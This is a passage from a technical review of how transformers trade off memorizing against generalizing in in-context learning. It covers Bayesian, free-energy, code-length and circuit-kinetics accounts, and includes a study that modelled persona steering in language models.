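R² is the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the formula reproduces, so a value of 0.97 leaves 3 percent unexplained. Agreement normally means the share of queries for which the network and the formula give the higher probability to the same label. With two labels, random guesses would agree half the time. Spearman's rank correlation depends only on the order of the values. If a network gave three colors probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the formula gave them 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the rank correlation would be 1. This makes it a rather lenient measure for the urn task, where the probabilities themselves are the prediction.

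All three output scores can also be high when the weights are wrong. In the earlier example with the prompt red, red, blue, changing the weight on M from 0.8 to 0.5 only lowers the combined probability of red from 0.68 to 0.65. With thousands of tasks, the predictions of M and G can be even closer, and then almost any weight reproduces the network's output.

The correlations with relative distance are better evidence, because relative distance divides by the gap between M and G. The fit did not use relative distance, but the fit and relative distance both rely on the same network outputs, so the correlations are not a fully independent check.

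A correlation this high mainly shows that the formula puts the border between M and G in the right place. Suppose half the points on a map match M exactly and half match G, and a crude formula assigns only weights of 0 and 1. If it gets 1% of the points wrong, split evenly between the two sides, its correlation is 0.98. The fitted border must therefore be close to the real one over nearly the whole range of D, which is impressive for three parameters. But the correlation is a weak test of how gradually the weights change near the border.

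Park, Lubana and Tanaka's method fits a separate mixing weight at every grid point, so no formula for the weights can describe the outputs better. The Bayesian formula replaces those 900 or more numbers with three. This does not prove that the Bayesian interpretation is correct, because three numbers are also enough to give the position, slope and sharpness of a border.

### What counted as a prediction

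According to the paper's abstract, in both the preprint and the NeurIPS 2025 version, the model "almost perfectly predicts" a transformer's outputs throughout training. The held-out points behind this claim come from the same grid as the fitted ones. If the team left out a network's outputs at step 50,000, for example, the fit could still include the same network's outputs from shortly before and after. A formula with three parameters can hardly overfit several hundred points, so once it matched the fitted points, it was very likely to match the held-out ones too.

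A harder test would be to fit the formula to networks trained on at most 256 tasks and then predict the behavior of one trained on 4,096, or to fit it to the first 10,000 steps and predict the next 90,000. The team came closest to this when they checked the predicted crossover times in a few much longer urn runs. They also refitted α, β and γ for every map, so the formula makes no prediction for a new context length or network width until someone has trained such networks and fitted it to them.

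The scores also leave out prompts from new tasks, although the team had 500 such sequences and used them to track the networks' losses.

The formula applies only after the two-hypotheses threshold, the point in training where a mixture of M and G begins to describe the network well, so "throughout training" also needs qualifying. Wurgaft and colleagues find this point by mixing M and G, with the relative distance as the weight on M, and measuring the mismatch between the mixture and the network's outputs. The mismatch starts high and falls quickly. For urns and classification, they apply the formula once the mismatch has fallen 80 percent of the way from its maximum to its minimum. For regression, they require 90 percent, because the 80 percent rule included part of the early phase.

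These percentages are judgment calls, and the rule is fairly lenient. If the mismatch fell from 1 to 0.02, the network would pass the 80 percent rule at about 0.22, more than ten times the minimum. Because the mismatch falls so fast, the exact cutoff may not matter much. A bigger limitation is that the theory cannot predict when it will begin to apply, because finding the threshold requires training a network and examining its outputs.

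The threshold also affects what the scores mean, since they show only how well the formula finds the right weights once a mixture works.

### The shape of the transition

The formula also predicts how a network moves from G to M. For a fixed D, M's weight should follow a logistic curve when plotted against $N^{1-\alpha}$ instead of N, because the log posterior odds increase linearly with $N^{1-\alpha}$.

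Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on urns with 8 colors, 128 draws and an MLP width of 256. They took α from the fit to the whole map, then fitted a separate curve to each of the 11 runs:

$$d_{\text{rel}} \approx \frac{a}{1 + \exp\!\big(-b\,(N^{1-\alpha} - N_0)\big)}$$

Here $a$ is the level at which the curve flattens, $b$ is its steepness, and $N_0$ is its midpoint on the $N^{1-\alpha}$ scale. The curves followed the measurements closely, even for networks with many tasks, which moved only slightly toward M during the run. But those networks are weak evidence for an S-shape, because they covered only the lower part of the curve, and many other curves also start with a slow rise.

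The separate fits also leave more freedom than the theory does. They use 33 numbers for the 11 runs, in addition to α. Rearranging the Bayesian formula shows that it fixes all of them:

$$a = 1, \qquad b = \gamma\,\Delta L(D), \qquad N_0 = \frac{\Delta K(D)^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}$$

The close fits support the general shape and the use of $N^{1-\alpha}$, but they do not show that the steepness and midpoint have the values that the loss difference and complexity require. Leaving $a$ free matters in practice because some networks level off before they reach $M$.

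The model also predicts that behavior changes fastest where M and G have equal odds, so a small change in training time or task diversity should have a large effect there. As evidence, Wurgaft and colleagues report that the second derivative of relative distance is largest at this border. The slope itself would be a better test, because a logistic curve is steepest at its midpoint. The second derivative measures how quickly the slope changes. It is zero at the midpoint and peaks on either side, where the curve has reached about 21 and 79 percent of its final level. On a map with a narrow border, the two peaks can look like a single band.

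The second derivative also comes from the fitted logistic curves, not the raw measurements. Any logistic curve bends most sharply near its midpoint, so the second derivative adds little to the evidence from the fits. The relative-distance maps support the prediction more directly because they show a fairly narrow border between the two regions.

### Wider networks memorize more

Widening the MLP moved the border toward higher task diversity, so at some values of D, a wide network resembled M while a narrow one trained for the same number of steps still resembled G. Raventós and colleagues saw the same shift when they enlarged their small regression network.

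The fitted β fell as width increased, and Wurgaft and colleagues describe the decline as exponential. A lower β shrinks the complexity penalty on M, so they suggest that larger networks may be less biased toward simple strategies. Their appendix lists only three widths, which is too few to distinguish an exponential decline from other smooth curves.

Even a small decrease in β can make the network switch to M much sooner. Suppose again that G takes 10,000 bits and M takes 90,000. The difference between these sizes, each raised to the power β, is 200 when β is 0.5 but only about 107 when β is 0.45. If α is 0.5 and nothing else changes, the network switches to M about 3.5 times sooner with the lower β.

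A wider network might also learn faster, which would mainly raise the fitted γ. Raising γ shortens every crossover time by the same factor, whereas lowering β has the most effect at high D, where M's table is largest. Fitting a wide range of D can therefore help distinguish the two changes. The theory does not determine in advance which parameter should change or by how much, so it describes the width effect without predicting its size.

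Limited capacity may explain some of the effect. The narrowest urn network has about 20,000 weights in its single layer, and the widest has about 80,000. A table of 4,096 urns with 8 colors each has 32,768 entries, so the narrowest network could have trouble storing M with any precision. A fit with only α, β and γ has no separate term for capacity, so such a limit might appear as a stronger preference for simplicity.

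### Evidence from other groups

No independent group appears to have published a refit of the three-parameter formula to the original networks or to new ones. Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula only on networks with the GPT-NeoX design, so its performance on other architectures is unknown. But other groups have reproduced some of the behavior that the formula is supposed to explain.

The closest match comes from Cagnetta and Christensen's urn experiments. In one comparison, they used 64 symbols and 128 draws per sequence, and averaged four runs with different urns, training data and starting weights. With 32 urns, the network's loss on familiar urns matched M's throughout the prompt. On new urns, its loss was higher than if it had given all 64 symbols equal probability. With 8,192 urns, twice as many as in any of the 72 maps, its losses on both familiar and new urns followed G's.

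These results support comparing M and G as the two strategies, but do not test the formula for the weights. Cagnetta and Christensen call the Bayesian framework phenomenological, meaning it describes the pattern without deriving it from the properties of the data. They try to derive it from those properties in their own theory, without fitted parameters.

Turnbull and Simon found the same order of strategies in kernel regression, a very different learner that makes predictions by comparing a new input with the training examples through a fixed measure of similarity. In one case with 16 tasks, their theory predicts that the error on new regression tasks falls toward G's as the training set grows, then rises toward M's. Experiments with up to 50,000 training sequences agree with the theory, which extends the curve to a trillion. This suggests that generalizing before memorizing does not depend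 on anything specific to transformers. Turnbull and Simon did not fit α, β or γ, so their work does not test the Bayesian formula.

Tasks with more than two strategies, such as Markov chains, would require a larger formula. Wurgaft and colleagues expect the extension to be straightforward, but they did not test it.

### An extension to language models

A formula of the same type also describes how language models respond to examples in a prompt. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) studied three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B). Wurgaft and Lubana worked on both this paper and the earlier one it extends.

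Researchers gave the models up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fitted a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. They then asked whether the model would say a new statement and measured the probability of the answer that matched the persona. As the number of examples grew, this probability rose slowly, then quickly, then leveled off near certainty.

They combined these prompts with activation steering, a method of changing a model's behavior by adding a vector to its internal activations. To find the vector, they subtracted the average activations for one set of prompts from those for a contrasting set. Their formula for the log odds of the persona over the model's default behavior is

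$$\log\frac{p(\text{persona})}{p(\text{default})} = b + a s + \gamma C^{1-\alpha}$$

Here C is the number of examples in the prompt, s is the steering strength, and b is the log odds without examples or steering. The parameter a converts s into a change in the log odds. On this account, steering changes the prior and each example adds evidence.

In a hypothetical case, let b be −6, γ be 1 and α be 0.5. Without steering, the persona becomes as likely as the default behavior after 36 examples. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, this takes 16 examples.

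Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four parameters to average behavior and tested them on steering strengths left out of the fit. For Llama, predicted and observed probabilities correlated at 0.98, averaged over five personas. Predicted and observed crossover points, measured in examples, correlated at 0.97. The formula also worked on a sentiment task in which the labels for positive, neutral and negative had been swapped and the model had to learn the new meanings from the prompt.

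The researchers chose the main personas because the models initially gave them low probability and reached nearly full accuracy within 128 examples. This choice makes a complete S-shaped curve more likely. Steering also followed the formula only over a limited range of strengths and had no clear effect on some other models, such as Phi-4-mini.

The formula used by Bigelow and colleagues resembles the formula for training mostly in its mathematical form. In the original model, training evidence has diminishing returns, while M and G make full use of every example in the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues apply the diminishing returns to the prompt instead. They also fit the prior odds directly, without estimating the complexity of any strategy, and their formula contains neither training time nor task diversity. Their results show that a sigmoid in $C^{1-\alpha}$ can describe how a trained language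 model responds to examples, but not whether the model's training favored strategies according to their fit and complexity.

No one appears to have published a test of that claim on language models trained on natural text. A test would need explicit versions of M and G, so that researchers could calculate their losses and estimate their complexities. For urns, the experimenter has a list of the training tasks and knows the distribution they came from, but nobody has either for web text.

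## Free-energy and code-length accounts of the same tradeoff

Wurgaft and colleagues assume that training favors simple strategies, and they fit the strength of that preference to the network's behavior. Two other groups tried to derive the preference. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) start from the number of weight settings that carry out each strategy. In *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024) start from the training loss, which equals the length of a compressed message. Both groups arrive at a tradeoff between fit and simplicity, but only Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues' account gives a time for the switch from the generalizing strategy (G) to the memorizing one (M).

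### Counting weight settings

A trained network has one particular setting of its weights, but many nearby settings make almost the same predictions. Carroll and colleagues consider a Bayesian reasoner who begins with a prior φ over all possible settings. After N training samples (samples here, not steps), the reasoner multiplies the prior probability of each setting w by exp(−N L(w)), where L(w) is its average loss. The total for a region U of the weight space is

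$$Z(U) = \int_U e^{-N L(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

The posterior probability of the region is Z(U) divided by the total for the whole space. The free energy of the region is −log Z(U), so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. A region can have a low free energy because it contains settings with a very low loss, or because it contains many settings whose loss is nearly as low.

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, gives an approximation for large N:

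$$-\log Z(U) \approx N L(u) + \lambda \log N$$

Here u is the best setting in the region, and λ is its local learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the loss rises with distance from u.

A network with a single weight shows where the logarithm comes from. If the loss rises with the square of the distance from the best setting, the integral is proportional to $N^{-1/2}$. The free energy then contains the term ½ log N, so λ is 1/2. If the loss rises with the fourth power, it is flatter near the minimum and λ is only 1/4. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. In a model with d weights that all matter independently, λ is d/2, but neural networks have a lower λ because their weights can move in many directions with little effect on the loss. One can think of λ as an effective number of parameters.

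Subtracting the free energies of the regions around M and G gives the log posterior odds of M over G:

$$\eta = N\,\Delta L - \Delta\lambda \log N$$

As before, ΔL is G's loss minus M's, and Δλ is M's coefficient minus G's. The odds are even when N ΔL equals Δλ log N. If Δλ is 50 and ΔL is 0.1, this happens when N is about 4,170. The reasoner favors G below that value and M above it.

With very few tasks, M may have both the lower loss and the lower λ, in which case G never leads. As D grows, Carroll and colleagues expect M's λ to rise and the loss difference to shrink, so the switch happens later.

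### The regression experiments

To test this, they trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on the regression problem of Raventós and colleagues. They kept the 8 dimensions and 16 examples but halved the noise variance to 0.125. D ranged from 1 to 32,768, and they trained one more network with a new regression vector for every sequence. All the networks started from the same weights and trained for 150,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each.

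The networks ended close to M with up to 128 tasks and close to G with 362 or more. The runs with 182 and 256 tasks finished in between, with their loss still falling slowly. With 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks fell toward G's during training and then rose to M's. The rise began later with more tasks, at step 2,570 with 16 tasks, 3,180 with 32, and 14,700 with 128.

Carroll and colleagues also traced each network's path during training using principal-component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Each set of tasks contained the smaller sets, so every network had trained on the same first regression vector. They generated 512 sequences from that vector and recorded a network's 16 predictions on each, so that every saved checkpoint became a point with 8,192 coordinates. They then ran a single analysis on about 2,200 checkpoints from each of 24 runs.

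The first component mostly tracks training progress. The second separates M from G, although the analysis uses no information about either predictor. With few tasks, the path leads straight to M. As D increases, it bends further toward G before turning to M, and above the threshold it goes to G and stays there. These two components account for only 27.5 percent of the variation. A bend is also weak evidence by itself, because even a random walk produces smooth curves in this kind of analysis. Carroll and colleagues trust the bend because it occurs when the error on new tasks changes direction.

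λ is harder to measure because it depends on the architecture, and M and G are formulas with no architecture. Carroll and colleagues used trained networks as stand-ins, with those trained on few tasks representing M and the one trained on unlimited tasks representing G. They estimated λ with the method that Edmund Lau and others introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). A sampler starts at the trained weights and takes small random steps, while being pulled both toward low loss and back toward the start. The estimate is the average rise in loss around the trained network multiplied by a constant, which Carroll and colleagues set to 30.

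M's estimated λ increased with D and overtook G's at about the number of tasks where transience begins, as the explanation requires. But it unexpectedly stopped increasing above 32 tasks. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks with more than 32 tasks had not fully learned M. The sampler had also not fully settled for the finished networks with few tasks, which are the ones that represent M.

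The plateau is a difficulty for the formula because the turning point came 4.6 times later with 128 tasks than with 32. If Δλ hardly changed, the loss difference would have to shrink by a factor of about four to explain this delay. So large a drop seems unlikely, since M needs only a little more of the prompt to recognize one vector among 128 than among 32.

Estimates of λ during training partly supported this account. In some runs with intermediate D, λ jumped at about the time the network turned away from G, as expected for a move to a more complex strategy. At somewhat higher D the jump was weak or missing, although λ still ended above its level in the network with unlimited tasks. In every run λ also fell late in training, possibly because some internal weights collapsed toward zero, as an earlier study had observed in similar networks. This fall may have hidden some of the jumps. The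 formula does not explain the timing of the fall, because a setting with the same loss and a lower λ is preferable at every N.

Carroll and colleagues compared their results with theory only qualitatively. They checked whether the losses and the estimates of λ moved in the expected directions, but did not use them to predict when a network would switch. Three smaller versions of the network behaved similarly, with slightly lower thresholds.

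### A growing penalty or a fixed one

The rational account has a complexity penalty fixed before training and evidence that accumulates in proportion to $N^{1-\alpha}$, whereas in the free-energy formula the penalty grows with $\log N$ and the evidence accumulates in proportion to $N$. Wurgaft and colleagues consider the two forms relatively similar, but note that the free-energy version does not account for the power law in neural network training.

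This omission has a large effect on the timing. If one sequence counts as one sample, then with Δλ at 50 and ΔL at 0.1, the networks of Carroll and colleagues would switch during their fifth training step. A larger Δλ would delay the switch only a little. Always predicting zero gives a squared error of about 8, so as long as the sampler's networks do better than that, 30 times the rise in loss cannot exceed about 250. A Δλ of 250 would still put the switch at around step 25, whereas the network with 128 tasks turned at step 14,700. The formula would need a slowdown like the one in the rational account to predict real training times.

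Nothing prevents a combination of the two. If $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ is again the effective amount of data, with N counting steps, the log odds become

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta\lambda \log\!\big(\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\big)$$

This separates two questions that the original formulas mix together: how fast evidence accumulates, and whether the penalty grows.

The crossover times are relevant to the first question. In the free-energy example, doubling Δλ moves the switch from 4,170 to about 9,120 samples, a factor of 2.2. In the rational account with α at 0.5, doubling the penalty multiplies the crossover time by 4. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted logistic curves against $N^{1-\alpha}$, and these fits support some slowdown but don't show whether the penalty is constant.

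Answering the second question would require following a network through a very long transition. If α is 0.5 and γ is 1, the effective data grow from 100 to 316 between steps 10,000 and 100,000, and their logarithm grows by only a quarter. A constant penalty could fit such a small change with slight adjustments to the other parameters, but it would have more trouble over several powers of ten. The measurements would also have to be taken while the network is a mixture, because the relative distance hardly changes once M or G has nearly all the weight.

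The two penalties differ most at the start of training. With a fixed penalty, G's lead is greatest before training and then shrinks. The lead grows at first if the penalty is logarithmic, and in the example it peaks at 500 samples, where η is about −261, before shrinking. This early difference is the hardest part to check because the formula holds only for large N and a network early in training resembles neither predictor. No published fit appears to compare the two penalties on the same networks.

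### From a posterior to gradient descent

The free-energy formula describes a Bayesian posterior, but people train transformers by gradient descent. A posterior can shift its probability mass to a distant region as soon as that region has the lower free energy. Gradient descent moves in small steps based only on the local slope of the loss, so it may never reach that region.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but they cite earlier work that found transitions in small autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input) to be consistent with Bayesian inference, and other work that used λ to detect new internal structure forming in small language models. They also cite the general theory of dynamical systems, in which flat directions around a landscape's critical points influence the paths through it. They therefore propose that some "as-yet-unknown principle" makes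 the loss and λ central to gradient descent as well, and they use the Bayesian formula as a qualitative guide to that principle.

This reply is plausible, but it makes the account hard to refute. For example, the formula implies that M should eventually be favored at any finite D, but the networks with 362 or more tasks kept using G until training ended. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may be "non-Bayesian pre-training", in which the optimizer did not follow the posterior. Without a stated principle for gradient descent, we cannot tell whether this result counts against the theory or only shows where the analogy stops applying.

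### Next-token loss as a message length

Elmoznino and colleagues begin with data compression. The shortest description of a large dataset consists of the true model p that generated it, followed by the data in a code based on that model:

$$K(\text{data}) = K(p) - \log_2 p(\text{data})$$

A learner that searched for the model with the smallest sum would balance simplicity against fit. No one can compute K(p), however, so they turn to a method called prequential coding, which never transmits the model. The sender and receiver run the same learning algorithm. It predicts the first item, the sender transmits that item in −log₂ p bits, and both sides update their model before the next item. If $p_i$ is the model after i items, the whole message has a length of

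$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=0}^{C-1} -\log_2 p_i(\text{item}_{i+1})$$

This code length is also a transformer's next-token loss, summed over a sequence. The transformer's weights correspond to the learning algorithm, and its activations after i items encode the current model. Under G, for instance, three red balls in a row from an urn with two colors have probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, which multiply to 1/4, so the message takes 2 bits.

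The sum contains no separate term for complexity, but it still penalizes complex models. They take more data to estimate, and each item that arrives before then takes extra bits to encode. For urns with m colors, G's excess loss per ball was about (m − 1)/(2C) after C balls. Summed over the prompt, this is roughly ½(m − 1) log C, which matches the free-energy penalty with λ equal to half the number of proportions the learner has to estimate. The two match because the free energy of a Bayesian learner over its whole weight space is the sum of its successive prediction losses. Carroll and colleagues apply this mathematics to weights learned from the training data, and Elmoznino and colleagues apply it to a model inferred from one prompt.

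The main experiment compared a transformer trained to minimize error on new items with a control trained to minimize error on labels already in the prompt. Both had to compress the prompt into a short summary, which kept the control from looking up the answer. The tasks were linear regression, sums of sine waves, and the code-breaking game Mastermind. With short prompts, the transformer trained on new items predicted better, especially on the harder tasks. With long prompts, the difference disappeared. When both had to fit a polynomial to 15 noisy points, the control used high powers to fit the noise, while the other fit a simpler curve close to the true one.

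The right objective did not always give the best results. On Mastermind with plenty of data, a small network trained from scratch on each code by gradient descent did better than the transformer. The best architecture also varied from task to task. GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model from 2024, predicted Mastermind answers less well than a rule that used only the frequencies of earlier answers.

None of this explains why a network would choose G over M, because M has the shorter code on average for sequences from the training tasks. With the two training urns from the earlier example, three red balls take 1.44 bits under M and 2 bits under G. M's table of urns is part of the learning algorithm, and the next-token loss does not include the length of the algorithm's program. Elmoznino and colleagues include this length in an appendix as K(T) and treat it as negligible for a short program such as gradient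 descent. They also argue that training on many datasets stops the algorithm from memorizing any single one, but it can still memorize all D tasks, as M does.

If one counts the table's length, the code length for N training sequences becomes N times the average loss per sequence plus K(T). G then has the shorter total until N ΔL exceeds the difference in program length, which is the rational account with no slowdown and with β equal to 1. During training, however, the optimizer minimizes only the loss, so any penalty for the table's length has to come from the architecture or from how the optimizer works. Elmoznino and colleagues mention reducing the complexity of the learning algorithm as an idea for future work. Their experiments also do not show the order in which the strategies appear, because they trained on a fixed 10,000 tasks and plotted error against prompt length once training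 had converged.

*Learning Source Structure* distinguishes learning a predictor that suits the whole family of sources, which a transformer does across training sequences, from inferring the source at hand, which it does within each prompt. The difficulty of the first depends on how much prior probability a randomly initialized architecture gives to predictors close to the right one. In one experiment, each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of hidden values that changed independently, and the code linking symbols to pairs was different in every sequence. Two-layer transformers did about as well as a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with four times as many training sequences nearly matched a Bayesian predictor that used the pairs. This fits the idea that complex predictors take longer to learn, but the larger networks had both more capacity and more data.

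A simpler experiment in the same paper measures M's advantage. One transformer was trained on coins that came up 1 with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with every bias equally likely. The best predictor is M with two tasks for the first transformer and G for the second. On the same sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, the first transformer needed 2.293 fewer bits than the second over 256 predictions, very close to the 2.290-bit difference between the exact Bayesian predictors. M therefore saves less than 0.01 bits per toss. However, the experiment did not compare M and G within one network, because each transformer was trained on the distribution that suited its predictor.

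## Circuits that learn at different speeds and share parts

The Bayesian and free-energy accounts compare M and G as finished strategies, by how well they fit the data and how complex they are. But gradient descent has to build each strategy from random weights, and some strategies start slowly. Several researchers therefore study the circuits behind M and G. A circuit is a set of attention heads and other components that carry out one strategy. Its growth depends on how much loss the other circuits leave for it to remove. On this view, the growth rates alone determine what a network does at a given time, so explaining its behavior doesn't require a posterior over strategies.

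### A race between memory and copying

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, worked out these rates for a simplified classification task. Each of the D tasks is a random vector of 63 numbers, called an item, with a fixed label of +1 or −1. A prompt shows 100 labeled items followed by a query, an exact copy of one of them. The network can answer from memory or copy the label from the context. Nguyen and Reddy tested copying with new items, and tested memory by querying training items that did not appear in the context.

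Nguyen and Reddy used a transformer with one attention layer followed by a three-layer MLP. When trained on far fewer than 10,000 items, it memorized the labels and failed on new items. With far more, it learned to copy instead of memorizing. Nguyen and Reddy argue that the MLP failed to memorize the larger set because it had too little time, rather than too little capacity.

To show this, they built a reduced model in which the two circuits are separate by design. The MLP receives only the query and produces one score. An attention head, which takes a weighted average over the positions in the context, produces another. The sum of the two scores is the log odds that the label is +1. The head has just two adjustable numbers, q and v:

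$$z_{\text{head}} = v \sum_{j=1}^{C} \frac{e^{q\, x_j \cdot x}}{\sum_{k} e^{q\, x_k \cdot x}}\; \ell_j$$

Here x is the query, and $x_j$ and $\ell_j$ are the items and labels in the context. q controls how strongly the average favors items that resemble the query, and v controls how much the result affects the output. When q is 0, the head averages all the labels equally, so the result contains almost no information about the query. When q is large, the head returns the label of the matching item.

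From small starting values, gradient descent changes the two numbers at these rates:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{u}{C}\left(e^{q} - r v\right), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{u}{C}\, v\, e^{q}$$

Time t is proportional to the number of training steps. The factor u is the average probability the MLP assigns to the wrong label, and r is a number between 0 and 1 that also depends only on the MLP.

These equations produce a long plateau followed by a sudden jump, as in the real transformer. At first the matching item is only one of the C items in the average, which slows progress by a factor of C. But a larger v makes q grow faster, and a larger q makes both grow faster, so growth accelerates and eventually produces the jump.

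Memorization slows the learning of copying through u, which starts at 1/2, when the MLP is guessing, and falls toward zero as the MLP learns the labels. When the MLP gives the right answer, copying it from the context hardly reduces the loss, so gradient descent barely strengthens the head. Until the head learns to copy, it has almost no effect on the MLP, which memorizes about as fast as it would without the head.

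If the items are too numerous to memorize, u stays near 1/2 and copying forms after a time of about

$$t_G \approx \sqrt{2\pi}\; C\, e^{-q_0}$$

where $q_0$ is the starting value of q. Memorization effectively slows the clock that counts toward this time. Nguyen and Reddy write the slowed clock as

$$I_D(t) = 2\int_0^t u(t')\, dt'$$

Copying forms when $I_D$ reaches $t_G$. If the MLP memorizes everything, $u$ goes to zero and $I_D$ levels off at a final value $I_D(\infty)$. If that value is below $t_G$, copying never forms.

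The theory does not say how fast an MLP memorizes, so Nguyen and Reddy measured it by training MLPs alone on between 500 and 50,000 items. The clock's final value grew roughly as $D^{0.7}$, which they call a memorization scaling law. Setting it equal to $t_G$ gives the task-diversity threshold:

$$D^{*} \propto \left(C\, e^{-q_0}\right)^{1/0.7}$$

The threshold should therefore grow with context length to the power 1.43, so doubling the context would raise it by a factor of about 2.7. Nguyen and Reddy measured an exponent of 1.41 in the full transformer. The agreement is impressive because the prediction relies on MLPs trained without any context.

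### Speed and capacity

The same quantity distinguishes a lack of time from a lack of capacity. If an MLP can never learn all the labels, u never reaches zero, so copying always forms eventually. Nguyen and Reddy call such a network capacity-constrained. Their own network was not capacity-constrained, since an MLP of the same size memorized 10,000 items almost perfectly when trained alone. Networks just above the threshold could therefore have memorized the labels, but copying formed first and left little loss to drive further memorization.

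This argument applies to their network and data, and they accept that capacity may matter elsewhere. Very uneven data can have a similar effect. If a few items are common and a great many are rare, as in a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 1 or less, the rare items keep the loss high, which gives copying more time to develop. This could help explain why Chan and colleagues found that data with many rare classes favors copying.

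### Differences between runs

The time needed to learn copying depends exponentially on $q_0$, which differs from run to run because the initial weights are random. Lowering $q_0$ by 1 makes learning take 2.7 times as long. If $q_0$ varies symmetrically around its average, the times are skewed, with a few runs taking much longer. Nguyen and Reddy found this long tail when they trained about 100 transformers at each of several context lengths, drawing new items at every step so that memorization was impossible. The median time grew in proportion to context length, as predicted, and the same held for a two-layer transformer.

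The proportionality may depend on how the network implements copying. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) use a different minimal task and a modified two-layer transformer, and derive that the time for induction heads to emerge grows with the square of the context length.

Near the threshold, small differences in $q_0$ can also decide whether copying forms at all. Suppose the MLP's error falls exponentially and the clock stops at 260 units. A run with a $t_G$ of 200 starts copying at time 381, and one with a $t_G$ of 240 starts at 667. Lowering $q_0$ by 0.1 would raise the second run's $t_G$ to about 265, which is past the 260-unit limit, so it would never start copying. Only a narrow range of starting values leads to very late copying, so most runs should either copy fairly early or not at all.

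Nguyen and Reddy confirmed this with about 250 runs near the threshold. At 9,666 items, the runs fell into two groups, with few in between, but a formula that depends only on N and D predicts the same result for every run. Kirsch and colleagues saw a similar split in 2022.

Another test changed only the balance of labels in the prompt. In ordinary prompts, the numbers of +1 and −1 labels differ by chance, and the query is slightly more likely to have the more common label. This weak clue pushes v upward before the head can find the match. Nguyen and Reddy predicted that copying would fail more often if every prompt had exactly 50 labels of each kind, because v and q could then both turn negative and lead the network to a worse solution. In about 20 runs at each D, many more networks failed to copy, and the threshold rose sharply. The Bayesian formula does not obviously explain this, since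 balancing the labels hardly changes the loss or code length of either strategy.

### Transience through weight penalties

Once copying has formed, it removes most of the loss, and memorization becomes very slow. In the reduced model, the remaining loss is about

$$L \approx s\, e^{-v} + \frac{\lambda}{2} v^2$$

The number s starts near 1 and shrinks as the MLP memorizes. λ is the strength of a penalty on v. Without the penalty, v keeps rising at a slower and slower rate, and the network can go on copying even after it has memorized every label.

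With the penalty, v settles where $v e^{v} = s/\lambda$. If λ is 0.001, v is about 5.2 when s is 1, but only 0.57 when s has fallen to 0.001. The copying circuit fades because stored labels have made it redundant and keeping it increases the penalty. In the full transformer, Nguyen and Reddy reproduced transience by penalizing the attention head's weights more heavily than the MLP's. Stronger penalties made copying fade sooner, and some prevented it from forming.

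This explanation does not fit easily with the 2023 experiments that introduced the term "transience", in which a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline. Nguyen and Reddy reply that a single penalty on the whole network affects both circuits, so its net effect is hard to predict. Their model also covers a special case in which the query is an exact copy of an item in the context. M therefore has no lasting advantage in loss over G, and something else has to remove the copying circuit. In the regression and urn tasks, M's lower loss could remove the circuit without any penalty.

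Their best evidence that the two circuits are nearly independent comes from runs in which copying faded. While copying is strong, its loss on new items is about $e^{-v}$. If no match is present, the head picks the most similar item. That item has the wrong label half the time, and the loss is then about v. The average loss on the memory test should therefore be v/2, or minus half the logarithm of the loss on the copying test. When v is 6, for example, the loss is 3 on the memory test and 0.0025 on the copying test. After copying has faded, the same relation should hold with the two tests exchanged. The measured losses followed both predictions closely.

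### A hybrid strategy

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found a much closer relationship between the circuits. They used the handwritten Omniglot characters from the 2023 experiments to train small transformers with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Flipping and rotating the characters produced 12,800 classes, each with 20 images and a fixed label. A prompt contained two labeled images and a query image from the same class as one of them.

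Copying appeared early and later vanished, as before, but the strategy that replaced it relied only partly on memory. The networks had learned which label belongs to each class, but they used this knowledge only to choose between the labels in the prompt. Singh and colleagues call this hybrid context-constrained in-weights learning. When the correct label was absent from the prompt, the networks almost never produced it. Even after a run 16 times as long as usual, accuracy was 0.08 percent, against 0.008 percent for random guessing. When the correct label was present but attached to the wrong image, the networks chose it over the other label 98.7 percent of the time.

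The hybrid makes sense for these data because every training prompt contains the right label. A Bayes-optimal predictor would also use the prompt to rule out the other 12,798 labels. Nguyen and Reddy could not have observed this difference because their task has only two labels, and both are practically certain to appear in a prompt of 100 random items.

Singh and colleagues tracked the shift by swapping the labels of the two images in the prompt. A network that copies then gives the swapped label, while one that uses the hybrid gives the label from training. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, as the network gradually shifted from copying to the hybrid.

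### How the strategies share a circuit

Copying in these networks depends on an induction head, which uses information supplied by an earlier layer. In the sequence A B … A, a head in the first layer copies information about A into the position of B. At the second A, the induction head in the second layer finds the position containing that information and copies B to the output. In the image task, each label's position contains information about the image before it, and the induction head retrieves the label whose image resembles the query.

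The hybrid uses nearly the same second layer. The main change is in the first layer, where the heads attend to the label itself instead of the previous image. Singh and colleagues suspect, but could not confirm directly, that this turns each label into a typical representation of its class, which the second layer can compare with the query.

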